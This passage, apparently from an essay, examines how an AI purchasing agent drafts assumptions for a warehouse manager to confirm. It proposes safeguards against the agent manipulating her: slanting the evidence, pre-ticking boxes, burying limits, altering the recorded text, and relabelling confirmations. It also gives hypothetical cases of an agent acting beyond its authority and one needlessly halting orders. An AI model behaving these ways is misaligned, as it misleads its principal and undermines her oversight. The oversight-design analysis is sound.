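An agent can also slant the evidence, for instance by showing only the month in which the usual supplier delivered late. A fixed rule avoids this, such as having the purchasing software display every order from the past three years. However, if the principal spends two minutes on the records for each of five items, the review takes ten minutes, more than a third of the time the draft saved.

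### Planted errors

Software could add a deliberately false statement to the list of assumptions, such as a wrong delivery address, and check whether the manager rejects it. If she confirms it, the software tells her it was false and asks her to review the list again before it gives the agent any authority. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

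Anthropic, in its permission experiment, and Ghosh and colleagues both planted errors to measure how carefully people were reading, but neither tested whether people read more carefully when they expect such errors. This is plausible, since the doctors who missed errors in drafted replies had little reason to expect any.

A planted error reveals little about any one list. Suppose the manager catches one third of errors and the software plants two in each list. She will catch at least one 56% of the time, even though she misses most errors. After ten such lists, the software could estimate her detection rate to within about 20 percentage points and use that estimate to decide how far to rely on her confirmations in the following year.

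The share of planted errors the principal catches will also overstate her attention if they are easier to spot than the real ones. Harder ones measure attention better, but she may later remember a plausible falsehood as true, so the software has to tell her which items were planted once she has finished. She should agree to the practice in advance, and the agent shouldn't write the planted items, because it could make them obvious. Each one takes her about as long to check as a real item and may try her patience.

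### Asking about a concrete case

In a concrete-case check, the agent describes one action that the agreed wording allows and asks whether it would be acceptable. A manager who agrees that "demand will rise by at most 30%", for example, is unlikely to picture all the different orders this wording allows.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap that such a check is meant to find. A user who asks a tool to create a file at a certain location has said nothing about the file's contents or owner, so many programs satisfy the request. A good written specification allows every program the user would accept, but it usually allows others too. A concrete case is a program that the specification allows but the user may not accept. If the user refuses it, the wording was too loose.

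Astrogator, a tool for the computer-management language Ansible, addresses the problem through the wording of what the user confirms. It uses a precise query that reads much like English. The user confirms that the query matches what they want and resolves any ambiguity the tool identifies, and software then checks the code against the query. Across 21 kinds of task, the software verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. These figures measure the code check, not how well people judge the query.

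The closest evidence about people comes from the small TiCoder study, in which judging concrete tests helped participants find the right program. Nobody seems to have tried this with a principal's assumptions.

For the warehouse, the system could simulate the agent's order and ask the manager, "On 1 December, 65,000 boxes of the current size would still be on the shelves. Is that all right?" The question may well remind her of the new box, even if the agent never considered a change of packaging. Answering takes her perhaps three minutes. Since an agent could choose harmless cases, a fixed rule should select them, for example by picking the outcome that leaves the most money tied up in stock.

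### Drafting before there is a plan

Most designs so far help the manager resist a draft's influence. Designs that try to make the draft itself fairer are largely proposals, supported only by indirect evidence.

An agent that has already chosen the express supplier will ask whether the manager would pay 25% more. To avoid slanting its questions this way, it could list its assumptions before it chooses. But Dewar and colleagues warned that a vague plan reveals few assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to work out several detailed orders without ranking them, such as one from the usual supplier, one from the express supplier and a series of monthly ones, and then list the assumptions behind each. The agent need only show the manager the assumptions that differ between orders.

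The agent should probably write this list in a new session. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that a language model's earlier answers shape its later ones, in ways that vary with the model, its release and the developer's instructions. A model that has just recommended the express order may therefore carry that recommendation into the list. A new session that contains only the manager's request and the company's records removes this influence, but not any preference for the express supplier that the developer trained into the model.

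None of this takes up the manager's time, unless comparing several orders makes the list longer.

### A second model with no stake in the plan

The manager could have a different company's model, which hasn't seen the agent's plan and earns nothing from the order, write a second list from the same request and records. Software then compares the two lists and marks items that appear on only one or have different figures. In the express-supplier case, the second list may well include the fact that two weeks' stock covers a ten-day delivery.

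Having the second model criticise the agent's list would be simpler, but a model may be swayed by what it reads first. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models a page of search results containing documents for and against a wrong answer. Putting the document for the wrong answer first made nine of the models adopt that answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected no such effect in nine of the ten. The two set-ups differed in more than the order of the documents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

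Claude Opus 5's results support the same conclusion. In trials that began with the document supporting the wrong answer, it adopted that answer 43% of the time if it never opened the document supporting the right one, and never if it did. A second model should therefore receive all the records together and write its own list of assumptions before reading the agent's.

Agreement between the two lists is still weak evidence, because models from different companies can slant the same way. Checking a second list also takes time. If it adds five items, the manager has ten to confirm, which takes 45 minutes at the earlier rate, nearly as long as writing five of her own. The software should show her only the differences that would change the order.

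A simpler alternative is to tell the principal which way the agent leans. In the experiment in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), some participants saw an overview of the values attributed to a writing assistant before using it and, as the title states, relied on it less. Disclosure had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, where most people still chose a sponsored book despite the warning and labels. It also requires someone who knows about the leaning and is willing to disclose it.

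### Software the agent doesn't control

If the agent builds the confirmation page, it can tick boxes in advance, list the price limit eleventh of fifteen items, or save a different sentence from the one the manager read. Separate software, similar to AP2's trusted surface, can prevent all three by shuffling the items, leaving every box empty and recording the exact text on the screen. This takes the manager no extra time, but the software can't check whether 25% is a fair guess.

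*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes software that also enforces what the parties agreed. The system runs the agent in isolation and carries out an action only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a model and a prompt that both parties fix when they sign. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The model rates this hotel 5 each time the agent asks, so the system blocks the booking without having to detect the commission.

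The manager could use a fixed judge in the same way for loose terms such as "reliable delivery", so that the agent doesn't decide what counts as reliable. But if both of her suppliers passed, the agent could still choose the express one. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their system enforces a contract even against a hostile agent, if certain assumptions about the software and tools hold. They acknowledge that enforcement can't correct a mistake in the agreement itself, so if she confirms 25%, the system will allow 25%. Writing the contract in a formal language also takes substantial work, although templates would help with routine purchases.

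### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

Under the contract law rule of *contra proferentem*, if a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may prefer the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. This gives the drafter a reason to be clear. In the United States, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts includes a version of this rule, and European Union law resolves doubts about a written consumer contract in the consumer's favour.

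Suppose the agent writes that the manager will accept prices up to 25% above the usual supplier's. That supplier charges 28 cents for a single order and 25 cents under an annual contract, so the limit could be 35 cents or 31.25 cents. The express supplier charges 35 cents, which only the higher limit allows. Under the rule, the agent has to apply the lower limit or ask the manager which she meant.

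The rule takes none of her time when she reads the list, though it may lead to more questions later. It removes the benefit of vague wording, but it can't help with a clear figure that is too high or an item the agent left out. Because an agent doesn't lose money as a company does when a court rules against it, the rule would have force only if the software that places orders applied it or the agent's developer had to pay for purchases that break it.

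It can also be hard to tell which reading is worse for the drafting agent, because the manager may not know which plan it prefers. A workable substitute is to choose the reading that gives the agent less authority. This will sometimes be the wrong choice. For example, if the agent reads "in stock" as two weeks' supply, the shelves might be empty after a snowstorm. The agent should therefore ask when the narrower reading could do serious harm. All of this is a proposal, and there appear to be no experiments on it with AI agents.

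### The warehouse list with safeguards

The most promising design for the warehouse combines open questions, a second list, rival assumptions and one concrete case, all on a page the agent doesn't control. The manager first answers three questions. What does she expect demand to do? Is anything about packing different this year? How soon after ordering does she need the boxes, and how much extra would she pay for speed?

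Meanwhile, the agent and a second model each write a list of her assumptions from the same records, without seeing her answers. The software saves both lists and drops the items her answers have already settled. It then shows her, say, three points where the lists differ, with the conflicting statements in random order and the relevant records above them. It also describes what would be on the shelves on 1 December under the agent's order and asks whether that would be acceptable.

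In the first season, either the question about packing or the case about leftover boxes could have reminded her of the August meeting and prevented $18,200 of useless stock. The following year, she would have written down her limit of 10% extra for speed before reading the agent's 25%. The agent could then have spent at most $30,800 on 100,000 boxes, instead of $35,000.

Her time might look like this, using the earlier figure of 15 minutes to repair a bad item:

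| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Three open questions, at 5 minutes each | 15 |
| Three pairs of rival assumptions, at 4 minutes each | 12 |
| Repairs, if one pair in ten needs one | 4.5 |
| One concrete case | 3 |
| Total | 34.5 |

A plain list of five took her 23 minutes, and writing her own took 50. The safeguards add 12 minutes, which cuts the saving from 27 minutes to 15. If each open question took her ten minutes, the total would be 49.5 minutes and she would save only half a minute.

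This combination leaves out planted errors, which reveal too little about a single list, and formal proofs, which are too much work for one season's boxes. It may still have too many steps. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who completed both exercises did not do significantly better than the control group, perhaps because the second exercise drew attention away from the first. Someone would have to test the whole sequence on managers, not only its parts.

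For a large order, the extra time is easy to justify. At the earlier rate of about $5 per item, 12 minutes of the manager's time costs roughly $13. If the expected loss from the assumptions is $1,000, the safeguards pay for themselves once they raise her detection rate by 1.3 percentage points. But with twenty small purchases a day, the full sequence would take more than 11 hours, so the only practical safeguards would be those that need none of her time, such as shuffled items, unticked boxes and a second model working in the background.

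## What does a confirmed assumption show about what the principal foresaw?

The warehouse manager's answers stay on file after she grants authority, and the agent may consult them when something happens that her request didn't cover. If the box supplier goes bankrupt in November, the agent has to decide whether she foresaw this possibility when she let it spend $40,000. If she did, it can probably carry on, and otherwise it should ask her. A tick beside an item about the supplier looks like good evidence that she foresaw it.

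### Held, adopted or unread

Suppose the item was "The present box supplier will stay solvent through January". The manager may have already believed this because she went through the supplier's accounts in the spring. She may have accepted it when she read it, with or without thinking it over. Or she may have ticked it along with the others without reading it. Her tick doesn't show which of these happened.

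How much it proves depends on how often she would also tick things she had never thought about. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she had already formed this belief. She ticks 95% of the items she already believes and 80% of those that are new to her, which is plausible given how many errors people let through in the earlier experiments. After the tick, the chance that she already held the belief is

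0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 34%

The tick raises the chance that the principal already held this belief by only four percentage points, from 30% to 34%. If she had instead brought up the supplier's finances herself, in answer to an open question, the chance would rise from 30% to 90%, assuming people mention 20% of what they already believe and 1% of what they don't. These figures are invented, but a tick will always be weak evidence of an earlier belief if people tick nearly everything.

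### How a question can create the view it reports

Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that many preferences are like the pitches called by a baseball umpire who says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In his view, people work out these preferences while answering a question about them.

Some of Slovic's evidence comes from bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave players an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price for the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas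 people making a choice pay more attention to the odds.

The form of the question had an even larger effect in a problem about road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In general, the consideration people think most important influences their choices more than the numbers they supply.

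A manager who chooses between "never run out of boxes" and "keep costs down" may therefore seem keen on fast delivery, although she would have written 10% if the agent had asked for her maximum premium. The pairs of rival assumptions recommended in the previous section reduce acquiescence but can still shape her answer in this way. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title, describes people as constructing preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones, and the nearest cue on a drafted list is the agent's sentence.

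This is more likely with some items than with others. Economists eventually made the reversals disappear, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, place goods on a scale from groceries, which people buy all the time, to clean air, which nobody buys. The manager buys boxes every month, so when she ticks a box price, she is probably confirming something she already knew. If she has never lived through a supplier's bankruptcy, she probably forms her view of it while reading the item.

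She may also have a firm sense of what matters without a figure for it. Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from various causes with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, but both gave nearly the same multiples of it (0.91 and 0.89 for a death from alcohol), so the dollar values they implied differed about a hundredfold. The manager may be sure that running out in December is worse than having boxes left over in January, and still have no settled view on whether avoiding a shortage is worth 10% or 25%.

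### Explanations given afterwards

Asking the manager in January what she meant in October is less reliable than it sounds. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people in a park rate moral statements, such as whether governments should be able to monitor email to fight crime. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who had supported a ban on monitoring appeared to have opposed one. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the reversed position. People with strong opinions noticed more often, but 31% of the reversals still succeeded when the person had marked the very end of the scale.

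Memories of events can change too. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping, answered questions about it, and then explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered. Most of those who missed the alterations later remembered the film in line with the altered answers, while only a small minority changed their recollection of details that the researchers had left alone. An agent that records its own wording as "the manager's assumptions" could therefore change what she later remembers thinking.

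These effects have limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how people in Argentina intended to vote after researchers altered their answers about politics. People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Stille and colleagues mention a study in which people missed only about 10% of the changes to answers about their own past rule-breaking. The manager would probably notice wrong measurements in the file for racks she had measured herself, but she is less likely to notice if it overstates how much thought she gave to bankruptcy.

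### Why an adopted belief may be good enough

A strong reply is that the agent needs to know what the manager wants and believes when she grants authority, and it doesn't matter whether she reached that view last spring or five minutes ago. If she reads the item about the supplier, thinks it through and decides to rely on the firm, she has foreseen the risk by the time of the grant. A belief formed this way may even be a better guide than an old one she never examined.

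Slovic supports this view, writing that a patient choosing a treatment could legitimately rely on quite different justifications, provided they are "thoughtfully derived". Gregory and colleagues likewise want people who design surveys of environmental values to work as architects, who help build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one that is already there. They judge the answer by the process that produced it, which should, for example, cover the different things people care about and exclude anything irrelevant.

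This reply is right about beliefs that the manager adopts after reflection, since the agent then has little reason to care who wrote them first. But her confirmation doesn't show whether she reflected, and an agent that benefits from a particular assumption will tend to propose it. The reply also works better for her aims than for facts, because she can't settle facts by reflection.

### Acting when it should ask, and asking when it should act

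Suppose the agent's list includes "If the current supplier fails, another firm can supply the boxes". This is true, and the manager ticks it in two seconds. In November the supplier goes bankrupt after delivering half of the 130,000 boxes. The agent finds the tick, concludes that she planned for this, and pays $18,200 in advance to a firm she has never heard of for the other half. If the agent had asked, she would have refused to pay in advance and borrowed boxes from another of the company's warehouses.

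The agent inferred too much from the tick. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) explains the error with a case from Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had agreed that doctors could remove tissue from their dead children, and objected when they learned that the doctors had removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill argues that the parents were right as a matter of logic. A person can agree to a statement without seeing what follows from it, and so without agreeing to what follows. In the same way, the manager agreed that another firm could supply boxes without agreeing to pay one in advance.

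An item missing from the list can cause the opposite error. Suppose the agent orders boxes every week, and in December snow delays a delivery by three days. The manager knows this happens most winters, which is partly why she keeps two weeks' supply. The agent finds nothing about late deliveries on the list, treats the delay as something nobody foresaw, and suspends all orders until she replies. She is on holiday for two weeks. By the time she answers, the agent has skipped two weekly orders, and new boxes take ten days to arrive.

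The agent left late deliveries off the list because they cost the principal too little to be worth asking about, so a reader can infer almost nothing from their absence about what she had in mind. Many of the things she knows best will be missing for the same reason.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes measures for both kinds of error. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that an agent carries out without referring them to a person. The over-escalation rate is the share of cases it refers although it had the authority to act. Armesto and Kolb want developers to report both rates together, since an agent that refers everything is safe but useless. The paper is conceptual and has no new data.

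They also suggest a way to avoid some of the guessing. In their example, a company lets an agent rebook an employee's trip if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The agent must get approval for anything else. The manager could similarly write "If the supplier fails, ask me before paying anyone else". For the two or three events that would overturn the plan, an instruction like this is more useful than any number of confirmed assumptions, because the agent no longer has to infer what she would want from what she believed.

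For other events, the agent can weigh the burden of asking against the harm a mistake could do. After the bankruptcy, two weeks' stock leaves plenty of time for her to reply, and $18,200 is at risk. After the snow, carrying on means placing the same order as last week.

### A record that keeps the answers apart

In the English business and property courts, lawyers often draft a witness's statement for the witness to sign, which raises a similar problem. Practice Direction 57AC, published by the Ministry of Justice, applies to trial statements signed since April 2021 and describes memory as "fluid and malleable". Under it, a lawyer who needs more evidence to complete a draft should get it by asking questions that don't suggest an answer, "not by proposing content for approval, amendment or rejection by the witness".

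That is almost exactly what the agent does when it asks the manager to confirm, correct or reject each drafted assumption. The comparison is useful but shouldn't rule out drafted lists. A court wants to know what the witness already remembered, so any suggestion does harm. The agent is also meant to remind the manager of things she has overlooked, which it can't do without suggesting them. The list can therefore be a good way to prepare a purchase but poor evidence of what she had in mind beforehand.

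A better record would let the agent use the list for both purposes. It would give each item one of four marks:

| Mark | Warehouse example | What it shows | How far the agent can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | Asked whether packing will change, she mentions the new box | She had the subject in mind, or thought of it without a suggested answer | Can treat related events as foreseen, within its instructions |
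| Corrected | She changes the price limit from 15% to 5% | She read the item and had a view, though the agent's figure may have influenced hers | Can act within the new limit, but should ask if a case is close to it |
| Confirmed | She ticks "the warehouse has room" | She didn't object | Can follow the plan she saw, but shouldn't infer that she prepared for the item to be false |
| Unconsidered | She says she had never thought about the supplier's solvency | She hadn't foreseen the risk before reading the list | Should take whatever precaution she then chooses, and ask if the risk materialises |

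If the principal rejects an item and says what is true instead, the item counts as corrected. An event that isn't on the list has no mark, and the agent should judge it by its consequences.

A confirmation deserves more weight if the manager adds how she knows. Someone can check "Measured the racks on 2 October" but not "It has always been fine", and Hall and colleagues' results suggest that people can produce reasons like the second for almost anything. If typing a reason takes her half a minute, the agent should ask for one only where an error would change the plan.

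The record should also keep the agent's original wording beside the manager's, the evidence on the screen, and the times when the item appeared and when she answered. If it stores only "prices up to 5% above last year's", nobody can later tell that the agent first proposed 15%. Under Practice Direction 57AC, lawyers should similarly keep dated notes of their interviews, and a witness's statement must list the documents the witness consulted. On important disputed points, witnesses should also say how well they remember. The direction calls for as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly revisiting a draft may corrupt a memory. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't keep asking the manager to reconfirm its list through the season and then count the extra ticks as extra evidence.

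The time a principal spends on the confirmation page is useful evidence mainly when it is very short. If she ticked fifteen items in twelve seconds, she didn't read them. If the page was open for ten minutes, she may have been reading or doing something else.

The separate software that runs the confirmation page should also keep this record. An agent that could change "confirmed" to "volunteered" could make the principal seem to have foreseen things she had only confirmed.

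### Who is responsible after a confirmation?

Suppose the manager confirmed that the packaging would stay the same, and the company now has $18,200 worth of useless boxes. If the agent bought the boxes with signed mandates, AP2 sets out how to check the mandates in a dispute. Software recomputes the code that ties the mandates to the merchant's cart and matches each mandate to its receipt. If both checks pass, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties "saw".

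This is enough to protect the box supplier, which can show that it sold what the mandates allowed. It doesn't show that the manager believed anything about packaging, or that she read the screen before signing. It also does little to settle a dispute between her company and the agent's developer, who may each say that the other should have known about the new box. AP2's specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how long the records must be kept.

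One argument for holding the manager responsible is that she had the power to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that consent rules give one patient a veto even against many expert doctors. It seems fair that someone with a veto should answer for how she uses it. Other people also need to be able to rely on a signature. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of an order form for a cigarette machine, although she hadn't read it, because she had signed it and nobody had misled her about its contents. If managers could take back their confirmations whenever a purchase went wrong, they would have less reason to read the assumptions carefully, and developers would have less reason to make agents ask for confirmation.

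The case against treating confirmation as proof of foresight draws on O'Neill's view that consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. Confirmation gives no such assurance if the agent leaves the cheaper supplier off the list, or sends the list the day before the shelves run empty. O'Neill also warns that long forms full of specific statements may protect administrators from lawsuits while turning consent into box-ticking. On this view, confirming fifteen dense items shows less about what the principal foresaw than confirming five clear ones, even though the longer list looks more thorough in court.

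People can form a preference while being asked about it, which strengthens the case against holding the principal solely responsible for a confirmed assumption. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors can't just inform patients and leave the decision to them, because doctors help form the patients' preferences in the process. This makes the doctor's role riskier, and MacLean wants doctors to perform it consciously and without dominating the patient. *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (Hill, 2008) makes the related point that how someone elicits a preference matters, including for the law. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agent wrote the assumption, chose the figure in it and decided what to leave out shares responsibility for the principal's answer.

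A confirmation should shift responsibility only for what the item plainly stated, and only if the manager was in a position to judge it. If "The company will keep the present box until January" was one of five short items, and she had heard about the new box in August, most of the blame is hers. If the item said "standard box" and came eleventh of fifteen, most of the blame belongs to the developer, even if nobody meant to mislead her, because the developer could have fixed the wording for every customer at once. If the list never mentioned packaging, she confirmed nothing about it, and the question is whether the agent should have asked. A developer could still argue that she knew about the August meeting and the agent didn't. That is a fair point about her request, but it has no bearing on what she confirmed.

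The marked record would help to settle such cases, though not always in the manager's favour. A developer could use the twelve-second time to show that the manager was careless, and the manager could use the same record to show that the agent had made the one item that mattered easy to miss by listing it among fifteen.

O'Neill's remedy is to let people ask for more information when they want it and withdraw consent easily. The agent could link each item to the orders or emails behind it, and the manager could withdraw her permission with one click. But some consent can't be withdrawn once someone has acted on it. O'Neill's example is an appendix, which a surgeon can't put back. The October order is similar, so before the manager confirms, the agent should tell her that she can change her mind about the boxes only until it places the order on 12 October.
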